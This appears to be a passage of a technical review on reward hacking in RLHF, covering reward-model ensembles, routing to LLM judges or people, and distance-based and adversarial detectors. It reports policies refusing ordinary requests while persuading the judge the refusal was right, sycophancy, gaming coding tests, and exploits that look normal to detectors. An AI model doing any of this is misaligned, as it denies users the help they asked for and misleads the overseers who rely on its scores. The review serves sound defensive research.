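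Results from reinforcement learning are less encouraging. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared several methods on a policy with half a billion parameters. Training on a single reward model improved the gold score by 1.27 points at its peak, compared with 0.94 for an ensemble's mean and 1.00 for the variance rule. The paper proposes a competing method, which achieved 1.43, so the researchers may have put less effort into tuning the ensembles. A lower peak might also be acceptable if quality held up better afterwards, which these figures do not measure. Still, the result suggests that using an ensemble can reduce the improvement from training.

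*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy to solve maths problems, using the combined judgement of several language models as the reward. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but the policy still collapsed late in training, when its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. It had apparently found answers that all the evaluators scored highly.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show how a shared error gets into a policy. They trained two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. Judges at their normal settings accepted too many wrong answers, so the researchers raised each judge's acceptance threshold until it accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

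At that setting, the judges rejected most correct answers about the capitals of former states. The policy correctly answered twelve questions about such capitals among the 750 used in training. One judge rejected eleven of those answers, and its policy then refused to answer 98% of the unseen questions about former capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the policy got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it hadn't forgotten them.

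A majority vote of five judges did almost nothing to prevent this. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two policies then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they knew. The judges came from different labs, but when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time. The problem did not show up in the policies' overall accuracy or refusal rates.

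These scores were too low, whereas most reward hacking involves scores that are too high. Requiring every judge to accept an answer would presumably have made the loss worse. Cautious rules like this protect against overrated responses, but they can also train a policy to avoid good responses that only one judge underrates. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, caused no such loss at its normal setting.

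Ensembles may work better if their members learn from different data. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) applied the worst-case idea to a method that trains policies directly on human or AI preferences, without a separate reward model. They split the data into two or more parts, trained a policy on each, and combined the policies so that a response was likely only if it was likely under every policy.

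An ordinary policy's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply. The combined policy's win rate rose and stayed up, and the approach also worked with a 34-billion-parameter model. Splitting the data into more parts made some results worse because each policy had less data to learn from. Splitting also can't remove a bias that runs through the whole dataset, since every part would contain it.

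### What a human second reader adds

The GRE's check scoring works because a person and e-rater tend to make different mistakes, so a large gap between their scores is a useful warning. The reward models in an ensemble usually learn from the same annotators' choices and often start from the same language model, so they are more likely to share mistakes, like two scoring engines built from the same essays. Texas's engine, which combines two models, has a similar weakness.

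In Kohli's data, the nine judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes across the three datasets, while human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 by the same measure. This rough comparison favours people because the correct answer was whatever most annotators chose, so a mistake made by most of them would count as correct. People do share some errors, and reward models can learn those errors from them.

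Still, an ensemble can partly replace a second reader. A human reader may never repeat a careless mistake, but a reward model repeats its accidental errors whenever it scores the same kind of response, so a policy can learn to exploit them. If other reward models don't share those errors, combining the models' scores removes much of the reward for exploiting them. The remaining errors come from the preference data, the pretraining or a tendency common to all such models, and developers need a scorer with a different origin to find them.

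### The cost

An ensemble costs less than human readers, but it multiplies the computation and memory needed for scoring. Five models would need to produce 62.5 million scores for the 12.5 million answers in the best-of-n experiment by Coste and colleagues. Five reward models with 7 billion parameters each would take up about 70 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes per parameter, compared with 14 for one. Coste and colleagues found little difference between four and five members, so developers probably gain little from adding more models trained so similarly.

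The cost of training depends on how different the models need to be. Fine-tuning five copies of an existing language model is relatively inexpensive. Pretraining five separate models, which worked better for Eisenstein and colleagues, costs far more, and few developers could afford it at the size of today's leading models. Using existing models from several companies avoids that expense, but Kohli's results suggest that those models are less independent than one might hope.

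*UMM-RM* (2025) lists several cheaper ensemble designs. The members can share one large model and each have a small scoring layer, or each add a small set of trainable weights to the shared model. The second option appears to resist reward hacking better. Both save money by making the members share more, which also makes shared errors more likely.

Developers can also average the weights of several reward models into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them. But this model gives only one score per response, so developers can't use disagreement between the models to find responses that may need a closer look.

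## Can doubtful rewards go to a stronger judge?

An ensemble can show that a reward is doubtful, but not whether it is correct. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built the closest counterpart in RLHF to adjudication. A fast reward model handles most comparisons, and a slower LLM judge takes over when the responses are unfamiliar to the reward model.

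### How the router works

This reward model takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the difference between the responses' rewards. When responses are scored separately, Bradley–Terry training can add arbitrary constants to the scores, and these would be hard to tell apart from real uncertainty. Comparing the responses avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues built the reward model from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it on 6,766 pairs of responses.

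The model represents each pair as a list of 4,096 numbers, φ, and calculates its uncertainty as

u = √(1 + 10 · φᵀΣφ)

where Σ is a matrix computed from the training pairs. The term φᵀΣφ is small if the training data included many similar pairs, and it grows as a pair becomes less like them. If it is 0.02, u is about 1.10, and if it is 0.10, u is about 1.41. With a threshold of 1.30, the reward model would keep the first pair and the router would send the second to the judge. The calculation needs only one model and one pass, and it lowered the reward model's benchmark accuracy by less than a point.

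The judge is DeepSeek-R1, a large model that writes out its reasoning before it picks a winner or declares a tie. Its verdict replaces the reward model's estimate, with a win counted as a reward gap of 2 and a tie as 0.

During training, the policy writes four responses to each prompt, and each response's training signal is its average gap over the other three. Suppose the reward model puts response A ahead of B by 0.6, C by 0.3 and D by 1.5. The average is 0.8, so training makes A more likely. If the pair A and D is unfamiliar and the judge prefers D, that one verdict changes the 1.5 to −2 and the average to about −0.37, so training makes A less likely.

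Four responses make six pairs, so a batch of 256 prompts produces 1,536 comparisons. The researchers could send the judge 200 requests a minute. At that rate, judging every pair would take nearly eight minutes per batch, while judging 18% of them takes less than a minute and a half. A delay that short is much easier to fit into a training run than a wait for a human adjudicator.

### Doubt that a better judge cannot settle

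A reward model's score can be uncertain because the model was trained on too few similar examples (epistemic uncertainty) or because people disagree about which response is better (aleatoric uncertainty). A stronger judge can reduce the first kind but not the second.

Both kinds can produce exactly the same prediction. Imagine two pairs of responses for which a model gives response A a 50% chance of being preferred. For the first pair, people split evenly. For the second, 95% of them prefer A, but the model doesn't know this. If we measure error by the squared difference between the prediction and each person's choice (1 for A, 0 for B), the average error is 0.25 in both cases:

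| Pair | Share preferring A | Error that no judge can remove | Error that a perfect judge would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| People disagree | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Model lacks data | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.2025 |

Paying for a stronger judge makes sense only for the second pair. Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026) turn this into a rule in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*: consult the stronger scorer if the removable error exceeds the cost of the call, and consider giving no verdict if the irremovable error is large. In reward modelling, giving no verdict could mean treating the pair as a tie.

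Xu and colleagues follow the same reasoning by routing on u, which is meant to measure only lack of data, while the reward model's estimated gap reflects disagreement among people. In Texas, human readers also found it hard to agree on some of the engine's low-confidence responses, so a router that ignored doubt arising from such disagreement might have saved some readings.

Separating the two kinds of doubt is harder with real data. Peale and colleagues got large improvements on artificial data, but on three real datasets of images and sentences, the two kinds tended to rise and fall together. After they corrected the weaker model's probabilities, routing by total uncertainty worked about as well as their method.

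*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) found a larger benefit on one of the same datasets, which has 100 human labels for each pair of sentences. The task was to choose a tenth of the pairs for extra human labels, when each pair already had zero to ten. Choosing by the judge's estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty, but choosing the pairs that had the fewest labels did about as well. This second result is encouraging for the router, because u also rises where human data is scarce.

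Asking the judge how confident it is seems a poor substitute. Lail asked a GPT-5.6 model to predict the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. The model's average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no useful information, and 15 when the description was informative enough to make its predictions almost exactly right.

### Results on fixed comparisons

Xu and colleagues first tested the router on two benchmarks with known answers. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of responses covering chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench has 11,943 comparisons, many of which pit a correct response against a wrong one in a more appealing style. As a control, the researchers sent the same number of pairs to the judge at random. These are the results when the judge saw 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs and 44.1% of the RM-Bench pairs:

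| Method | RewardBench accuracy | Time | RM-Bench accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 87.3% | 107 s | 68.0% | 518 s |
| Random routing | 89.1% | 541 s | 77.1% | 2,615 s |
| Routing by uncertainty | 91.6% | 609 s | 81.9% | 3,007 s |
| Judge on every pair | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

On RewardBench, the router got 86% of the improvement available from full judging with fewer than half the calls. On RM-Bench, it got 69%, compared with 45% for random routing.

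Routing by uncertainty cuts judging time by less than it cuts the number of calls, because the judge spends longer on uncertain pairs. A fairer comparison gives uncertainty-based and random routing the same time. On RewardBench, routing the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds and reached 90.6%, while random routing took 541 seconds and reached 89.1%. So the router's advantage isn't just due to longer calls.

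Most of the benefit came from subjects in which the judge was much better than the reward model. Accuracy on RM-Bench's maths questions rose from 59.5% to 83.5%, and on code from 54.2% to 78.3%. On safety questions, the reward model already scored 91.2% and the judge scored 92.0%, so there was little to gain. On RewardBench's chat questions, routing reached 98.3%, above the judge's 95.5%. The reward model is more accurate than the judge on some pairs, which is a reason to leave familiar pairs to it even if judging took no extra compute.

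### Much smaller gains in training

The researchers then trained policies with the router and tested them on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended questions. GPT-4.1 compared each policy's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The starting model won 24.5% of the comparisons, and training without the judge raised this to 28.1%. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to the judge gave 29.8%, while sending a similar number of randomly chosen pairs gave 28.5%.

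The confidence intervals in the appendix for these win rates overlap heavily. They are 27.6% to 31.7% with the router, 26.2% to 29.7% without a judge and 26.5% to 30.3% with random routing. Two other policies, trained with smaller amounts of random routing, had win rates of 26.5% and 27.7%, both lower than the policy trained without a judge. Either the judge's verdicts did some harm when mixed in at random, or differences of this size are mostly noise.

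Uncertainty routing beat random routing at all three thresholds on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which is some evidence of a real effect. But the gains are small, and the researchers did not train a policy with the judge on every pair, so we don't know how much improvement was possible.

The gains may have been small partly because the policy's responses were fairly similar to the reward model's training data. A threshold of 1.30 sent over 40% of the benchmark pairs to the judge but only 9% of the pairs in policy training. The policy also trained on just 19,456 prompts, or 76 batches, so it had little time to drift.

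In a longer run, more pairs should cross a fixed threshold as the policy's responses become stranger. This is useful because the judge would get more work as the reward model became less reliable, but it would also make the number of calls unpredictable. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold to keep requests within the judge's limit, but then, as with Texas's percentile threshold, the number of calls would stay the same however unreliable the reward model became.

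### Errors that never reach the judge

Neither the GRE's adjudication nor Texas's routing sends an essay for further review when the scorers confidently overrate it. The router has a partial advantage here because u depends on how familiar a pair is, so an unfamiliar pair goes to the judge even if the reward model strongly prefers one response.

Routing misses mistakes the reward model makes on familiar kinds of answers, though. If annotators tended to choose longer answers, the training data will contain many long answers, and the model's preference for them won't cause the router to send a comparison to the judge. The hardest RM-Bench comparisons, in which style favours the wrong response, show how much this can matter. The reward model alone was right on 44.9% of them, worse than guessing. Routing raised this to 65.3%, but sending them all to the judge would have raised it to 78.9%.

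Other measures of doubt can do much worse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and tried to predict where a more trusted score would help most. Checking the quarter of prompts with the smallest margins between the two highest scores improved the chosen answers no more than checking a random quarter.

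In a sample of 500 prompts, the top two scores were tied 99% of the time, so the margin between them contained almost no information. A clear margin sometimes came from a hard prompt on which the judge had confidently picked a bad answer, and those mistakes tended to be serious. It worked better to ask GPT-5 for a range around each score and send the prompts with the widest ranges to the stronger judge. This captured 26% of the possible gain, compared with 5% for margins.

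*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that a judge's confidence predicts its agreement with people less reliably as the number of candidate responses grows. The router compares responses two at a time, which should avoid some of this problem.

### When the policy learns to fool the judge

The LLM judge's verdicts become part of the policy's reward, so the policy is trained on its adjudicator's decisions, whereas an examinee gets no such practice. Several experiments have trained policies against such judges directly, without a router.

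In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then trained policies against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps. When the small judges answered directly, the policies' scores from the larger model eventually fell, as in earlier overoptimisation experiments. When the small judges reasoned first, those scores kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

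When the researchers read the responses behind this apparent success, they found that one policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text persuading the judge that refusing was correct. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the larger model's instructions to target the trick, but it still worked.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger model, about 90% of the time. Policies built from two other models did less well on that test, so such tricks don't always transfer. Still, being stronger is clearly not enough to make a judge a safe adjudicator.

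These results also affect how much weight to give the router's gains in training, because GPT-4.1 judged those Arena-Hard comparisons too, although on an earlier version of the benchmark. The policies probably had too little time in only 76 batches to learn anything that elaborate, so their results are weak evidence about what would happen in a run ten times as long.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied which of a judge's weaknesses a policy exploits first. The judges checked answers to maths problems, and some accepted responses that contained no real answer. The researchers first fine-tuned most of the policies to produce such responses occasionally. Policies learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs, which used seven judges.

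The best predictor was exposure, which Lyu and colleagues define as how often the policy produces a trick multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. If a policy writes 256 responses per step and uses a trick in 2% of them, and the judge accepts the trick 60% of the time, the policy gets about three undeserved rewards per step. In the 12 runs with exploitation, the trick with the highest exposure always took off first. In the main runs, no trick with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step took off.

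This suggests routing could partly protect the judge. If only 18% of the responses containing the trick reached the judge, the three rewards per step would fall to about 0.55. But responses with no real answer would probably look unfamiliar to the reward model, so the router might send nearly all of them to the judge, which would then make the decisions on the responses that exploit it.

Hard prompts add to the risk. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on problems that the policy rarely solved. On such problems, a trick is often the only response that earns a reward, and training reinforces it strongly. A router that sends difficult pairs to the judge could concentrate the judge's work on these same problems.

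Accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor basis for choosing an adjudicator. One judge was 97.9% accurate, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was 93.3% accurate, and policies exploited it in only one run. A verifier with just half a billion parameters almost never accepted the tricks, and no policy exploited it. Developers should test a possible adjudicator on deliberately bad responses as well as normal ones. Fixing weaknesses one by one may not be enough, because in four further runs that each blocked one trick, the policy learned a different one every time.

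### Sending doubtful cases to people

Human adjudicators would be harder for a policy to optimize against, because they could read only a small share of its responses. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators and adding the results to the reward model's training data, but did not test this.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested how well routing between people and AI works on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether a model is being deceptive or a plan is unsafe. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of them, and the most common answer among three human raters was right on 62.5%. The raters' most common answer was right and the model's was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a perfect router would have reached 78.0%.

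The actual routers captured almost none of this. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human or AI answers, they averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources used alone, even though the researchers chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results. The routers often failed to identify the questions the model had got wrong, and Shi and colleagues warn that mistakes the model makes with high confidence may never reach a person.

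People still seem to offer something that a second model does not, because their errors were less correlated with a model's errors (0.41) than Claude Sonnet's were with Gemini's (0.60). This advantage shrank when raters saw the AI's suggestions. On questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% when raters chose from a list of answers it had proposed. Texas's practice of hiding the engine's score from its readers therefore seems sensible. The raters were online workers, so trained experts might have resisted bad suggestions better.

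Sending doubtful cases to people has worked better before policy training begins. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had a language model label pairs of responses and trained a reward model on those labels. If the reward model disagreed with a label it had been trained on, or barely agreed with it, the label was likely to be wrong. Sending people a selection of these pairs and repeating the process produced labels about as accurate as full human annotation, with 6–7% of the human work.

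This method dealt with confident errors in two ways. When the reward model strongly contradicted a label, the system automatically reversed the label. People also checked a very small sample of the labels that looked most reliable, in case the language model had misunderstood the task altogether. Human labelling can take days at this stage without delaying a policy. But the pairs come from a fixed dataset, so they can't include the new kinds of response that a policy later learns to write.

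## Can a training run detect responses its reward model was not built to score?

As training changes what a policy writes, the policy may produce responses unlike any its reward model learned from, and their scores may be unreliable. Out-of-distribution detection is more general than essay flags, most of which target a single known abuse. Developers turn each response into a vector (a list of numbers), measure its distance from a reference set of ordinary responses, and act if the distance is large.

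The numbers usually come from inside the reward model, which converts a text into hundreds or thousands of them before calculating a score. Xu and colleagues' router used a vector of such numbers to decide which comparisons needed a stronger judge. Developers can also use the distance to lower the reward for unusual responses, or to trigger an alarm so they can stop the run or read some responses.

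### Measuring how unusual a response is

Straight-line distance is a poor measure, because some features vary more than others and many rise and fall together. Mahalanobis distance allows for both:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here s is the response's vector, μ is the average vector in the reference set, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together.

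Suppose the vector has only two features, length (a) and amount of detail (b). Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because longer responses usually contain more detail. The formula becomes D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36. Two long responses then get very different results:

| Response | a | b | Straight-line distance | D² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
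| Long and detailed | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.4 | 0.11 |
| Long and padded | 2 | −2 | 2.83 | 40 | 0.000000002 |

The p-value is the share of reference responses that should lie at least this far out if the features follow a normal distribution. With two features, p = exp(−D²/2), so a cut-off of 0.01 corresponds to a D² of about 9.2. Only the padded response has a larger D². With more features, p comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared normal variables.

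### InfoRM

A standard reward model's vector can contain many details that have nothing to do with what people prefer, and an odd value for one of them can make a good response look strange. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model called InfoRM to remove such details. It compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers, adds random noise and calculates the reward from the result. Training maximises

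(information about which response people prefer) − β · (other information about the response)

InfoRM penalizes a reward model for keeping details about a response, so keeping a detail improves the training objective only if the detail helps to predict preferences. Policies trained on InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than policies trained on a standard reward model, which suggests that the penalty removed some of the length bias.

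Miao and colleagues use responses from the policy's starting model as their reference set. During training, they calculate a p-value for each of the policy's responses and track the share below 0.01. If the features were exactly normal, about 1% of the starting model's own responses would fall below this cut-off. A check of 500 responses would then produce about five flags by chance, so 40 flags would be a clear warning about the run, even if nobody knew which of the 40 responses were bad.

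The researchers tested this with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labeled responses as reward hacking if they were repetitive, overcautious or off-topic. These responses consistently lay much farther from the reference set than the policy's other responses. When a standard reward model was used for training, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Straight-line distance and cosine similarity did not separate hacked responses from normal ones. Outliers also did not reliably indicate hacking when the vectors came from a standard reward model, so developers probably can't use this detection method with whatever reward model they already have.

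Miao and colleagues also tried the distance as a penalty, subtracting 0.1 × D from each reward. GPT-4 then compared policies trained on InfoRM with and without the penalty. The table shows how often it preferred each one, leaving out ties:

| Model | Helpfulness prompts: with penalty / without | Harmlessness prompts: with penalty / without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.2% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 16.3% |
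| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% / 20.8% | 43.6% / 17.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.5% / 19.4% | 42.0% / 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5% / 28.1% | 34.8% / 19.6% |

The penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone had not fully prevented hacking. On helpfulness prompts, most of the improvement came from InfoRM itself. With Llama 2, the InfoRM policy won 58.5% of comparisons against a policy trained on a standard reward model and lost 13.9%. Adding the penalty only changed these figures to 59.8% and 10.9%.

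The distance penalty also beat a KL penalty on InfoRM, by 57.0% to 13.0% on Llama 2's helpfulness prompts and by 30.0% to 24.2% on its harmlessness prompts. Miao and colleagues explain that a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model's word choices, while the distance penalty lets it reword a response freely as long as the compressed vector stays ordinary.

GPT-4 judged both the quality of responses and which ones counted as hacking throughout. Its three criteria cover crude failures, and a fluent, persuasive but false answer would not have met any of them. The researchers show the separation between hacked and normal responses in plots rather than error rates, so it is hard to say how many false alarms a developer should expect.

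### When an unusual response is a better one

Essay-scoring software flags unusual essays by comparing each one with other students' essays, which a good essay should resemble in most of the ways the software measures. In a training run, a policy's responses are compared with its own earlier ones, which developers are trying to improve on. If the policy learns to solve problems that the starting model always got wrong, its correct solutions could be outliers.

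In the InfoRM experiments, normal responses stayed close to the starting model's. But those policies were learning to give better answers to everyday requests, which may not require anything very new. Training that teaches new abilities could produce legitimate responses that are outliers, so developers need to read some of the outliers before deciding that the policy is hacking.

In medical imaging, too, detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting errors. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that feature-based methods were better than confidence-based methods at spotting unfamiliar images, but worse at spotting images the model got wrong. A reward model can likewise score an unfamiliar response correctly or a familiar one badly.

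### Distance from the reward model's training data

Developers can avoid part of this problem by measuring distance from the responses that the reward model learned from, instead of those of the starting model. A response can then be new to the policy without counting as unusual. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, took this approach in a method called AdvPO. They calculate the uncertainty of a reward as

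U = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where e is the response's vector in the reward model's last layer, M is a matrix that summarises the vectors of all the preferred and rejected training responses, and b sets the scale. Like the router's measure of uncertainty, U grows as responses become less familiar.

In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, U rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards grew. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models was a less reliable signal, and on a summarisation task it did not rise steadily with the gap. This is consistent with ensemble members sharing blind spots.

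AdvPO penalises uncertainty in the policy's average response rather than in each response separately. It considers the least favourable reward model that is still plausible given the training data, which gives a penalty of b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g), where g is the difference between the policy's average vector and the average vector of some acceptable reference responses. Two responses that are unusual in exactly opposite ways cancel out and add nothing to the penalty. The policy can therefore keep its variety, but rare exploits receive little penalty. If 5% of responses use an exploit and the rest stay the same, the average moves by only 5% of the exploit's deviation.

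GPT-4 and human labellers compared the resulting policies. AdvPO beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 31% to 20% on dialogue and by 75% to 18% on summaries. Penalising each response separately for its uncertainty gave smaller leads, of 33.5% to 27% and 50% to 30%. But much of AdvPO's advantage on summaries came from its high-quality reference summaries, and its lead shrank to 55% to 39% when ordinary training also used them. These models are now old, but the uncertainty calculation takes little compute and would work on any reward model whose internal vectors developers can read.

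### Training a detector on exploits

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a detector on examples of exploits instead of treating everything unusual as suspicious. The examples come from a second language model, called the Hacker, which learns to earn high rewards from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. The detector, called the Auditor, uses the reward model's internal vector to estimate the probability that a response is genuine.

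Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are good, so labelling all of them as exploits would give the Auditor false training labels. The researchers select as exploits only those that score higher than the human-preferred response but differ from the rejected response in a different direction than the preferred response does. They also keep old exploits that are hard for the Auditor to detect, so that it does not forget them when the Hacker's exploits change.

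They then freeze the Auditor and train the real policy on

reward × (probability that the response is genuine)^γ

With γ = 2, a response with a probability of 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and one with a probability of 0.2 keeps only 4%. This works only if rewards are positive. A reward of −1 would rise to −0.04 for the suspicious response, which would encourage the exploit. Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the zero point of the reward scale, so developers have to set it.

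The tests covered three kinds of hacking: agreeing with users who are wrong (sycophancy), writing overlong summaries, and passing a coding task's tests without properly solving the task. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length (tokens) | Gamed coding tasks | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
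| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward model ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| InfoRM (2024 version) | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The policy kept almost all the helpfulness that ordinary RLHF added, but little of the extra sycophancy. It still gamed nearly five times as many coding tasks as the starting model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to InfoRM, because the 2024 version had no distance penalty.

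Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's exploits, without using the Auditor, left sycophancy at 43.1% and gaming at 32.3%. The Auditor therefore provides a benefit beyond that of retraining on bad examples. It also requires more computing, and developers need full access to the reward model to use it. The project took about 72 hours on eight graphics processors.

### How many good responses does a detector flag?

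Among high-scoring responses, the Auditor wrongly flagged 4.4% to 6.8% of the genuine ones and missed 5.2% to 8.6% of the exploits. The share of its flags that are correct depends on how common exploits are. At its error rates for sycophancy, if 100 of 10,000 responses were exploits, the Auditor would correctly flag about 91 of them and wrongly flag about 673 genuine responses. If exploits made up 26% of the responses, more than four-fifths of the flags would be correct.

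Early in a run, most flags could be false alarms. If people review the flagged responses, false alarms take some of their time. Penalizing flagged responses can do more lasting harm, because it may lower the reward for the same kind of good response in every batch until the policy stops writing it. LLM judges caused a similar loss when they kept rejecting correct answers about former capitals.

The Auditor's graded penalty reduces this danger. On average, genuine responses with high scores kept about 80% of their reward, while exploits kept 5% to 7%. But the penalty also reordered the genuine responses. Their rankings before and after the penalty had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.75, so the policy sometimes got more reward for the worse of two genuine responses, as judged by the original reward model.

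The error rates may also be optimistic. Beigi and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.82, which is the chance that the Auditor scores a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine response. A detector with the error rates above would have an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same responses, so the two sets of figures must come from different tests.

Unfamiliar kinds of exploits are harder to detect. An Auditor trained on sycophancy and tested on length bias, or the reverse, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. When it was trained on code gaming and tested on either of the other two, or the reverse, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. ETS's BABEL detector had a similar limitation.

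### Exploits that look normal

InfoRM calculates the reward from the compressed vector alone, so an exploit can raise the reward only by changing that vector. But the new vector may be one that excellent responses normally have. The exploit then has the same reward and distance as an excellent response, and no calculation on the vector can distinguish the two.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show this kind of overlap with images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a model to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could identify dogs as unfamiliar. Training had never required the model to distinguish dogs from cats, so it gave them similar vectors, and the AUC was 0.537. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise reports that distance methods work well on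 images far from the training data but less well on images close to it.

Li and colleagues found that irrelevant features in larger image models lowered the AUC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. InfoRM's compression may help with this, but it could also make the overlap worse, because a vector with less information leaves fewer ways to tell two responses apart.

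The p-values are another source of error. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that features in image models depart strongly from the normal distribution the method assumes, and that unfamiliar images with short feature vectors are mistaken for familiar ones. Miao and colleagues bring their reference set closer to a normal distribution by removing its most extreme responses. This stabilises the test, but it could also make the test flag some of the starting model's ordinary responses as outliers.

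Small errors matter when there are many features. With 128 features, the average D² is 128 and the cut-off for p = 0.01 is about 168, so a response would exceed the cut-off if every feature were 15% farther from its average than usual. Developers could check the false-alarm rate by running the alarm on fresh responses from the starting model.

An exploit can leave traces even when its reward looks normal. Beigi and colleagues collected 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits with almost the same average reward, 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor's estimated probability that a response was genuine averaged 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34. The reward model's internal vector, which the Auditor read, evidently contained information that the final score did not. The researchers acknowledge that their method may miss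 exploits that move in the same direction as human preferences, or that come from faults in the preference data, such as a bias shared by most of the annotators.

### Penalty or alarm?

When a detector lowers the reward, it becomes part of what the policy optimises. With InfoRM's penalty of 0.1 × D, a response ten units farther from the reference set has to earn more than one extra point of reward to score higher overall. The policy can reduce the penalty by writing ordinary good answers or by finding exploits closer to the reference set, and training reinforces both.

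When training penalises distance, a low distance is much weaker evidence that no hacking is occurring. Miao and colleagues cite the small share of outliers in runs with the distance penalty as a sign that it prevents hacking, but the penalty would reduce that share even if it only changed the form of the hacking. The GPT-4 comparisons are better evidence. Uncertainty also stayed stable during AdvPO training while it rose during ordinary training, but this evidence has the same weakness because AdvPO optimises against a closely related quantity.

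An alarm doesn't affect the reward, so no update trains the policy to avoid it. Miao and colleagues also tested this use by training policies on a standard reward model, tracking the share of outliers in InfoRM's vectors, and stopping training early when that share indicated hacking. These policies did much better than those trained without early stopping, and better than those trained with a KL penalty. Developers who keep restarting a run with new settings until the alarm doesn't go off still select somewhat for policies that avoid it, but this selection among a few settings is much weaker than an update after every batch.

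An alarm reveals a problem but doesn't fix it, whereas a penalty lets training continue. If the developers restart from an earlier copy of the policy with the same reward model, the policy may well find the same exploit again.

Penalties are safest when the detector is exact. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a policy could cheat on a coding task only by editing certain files, and a file comparison caught every case. With a fixed penalty for cheating, the policy's true performance recovered and kept improving. Larger penalties also reduced one model's hacking rate on two other coding benchmarks, from 0.38 to 0.15 and from 0.14 to 0.03. Few judgements about the quality of writing allow a check as exact as the file comparison.

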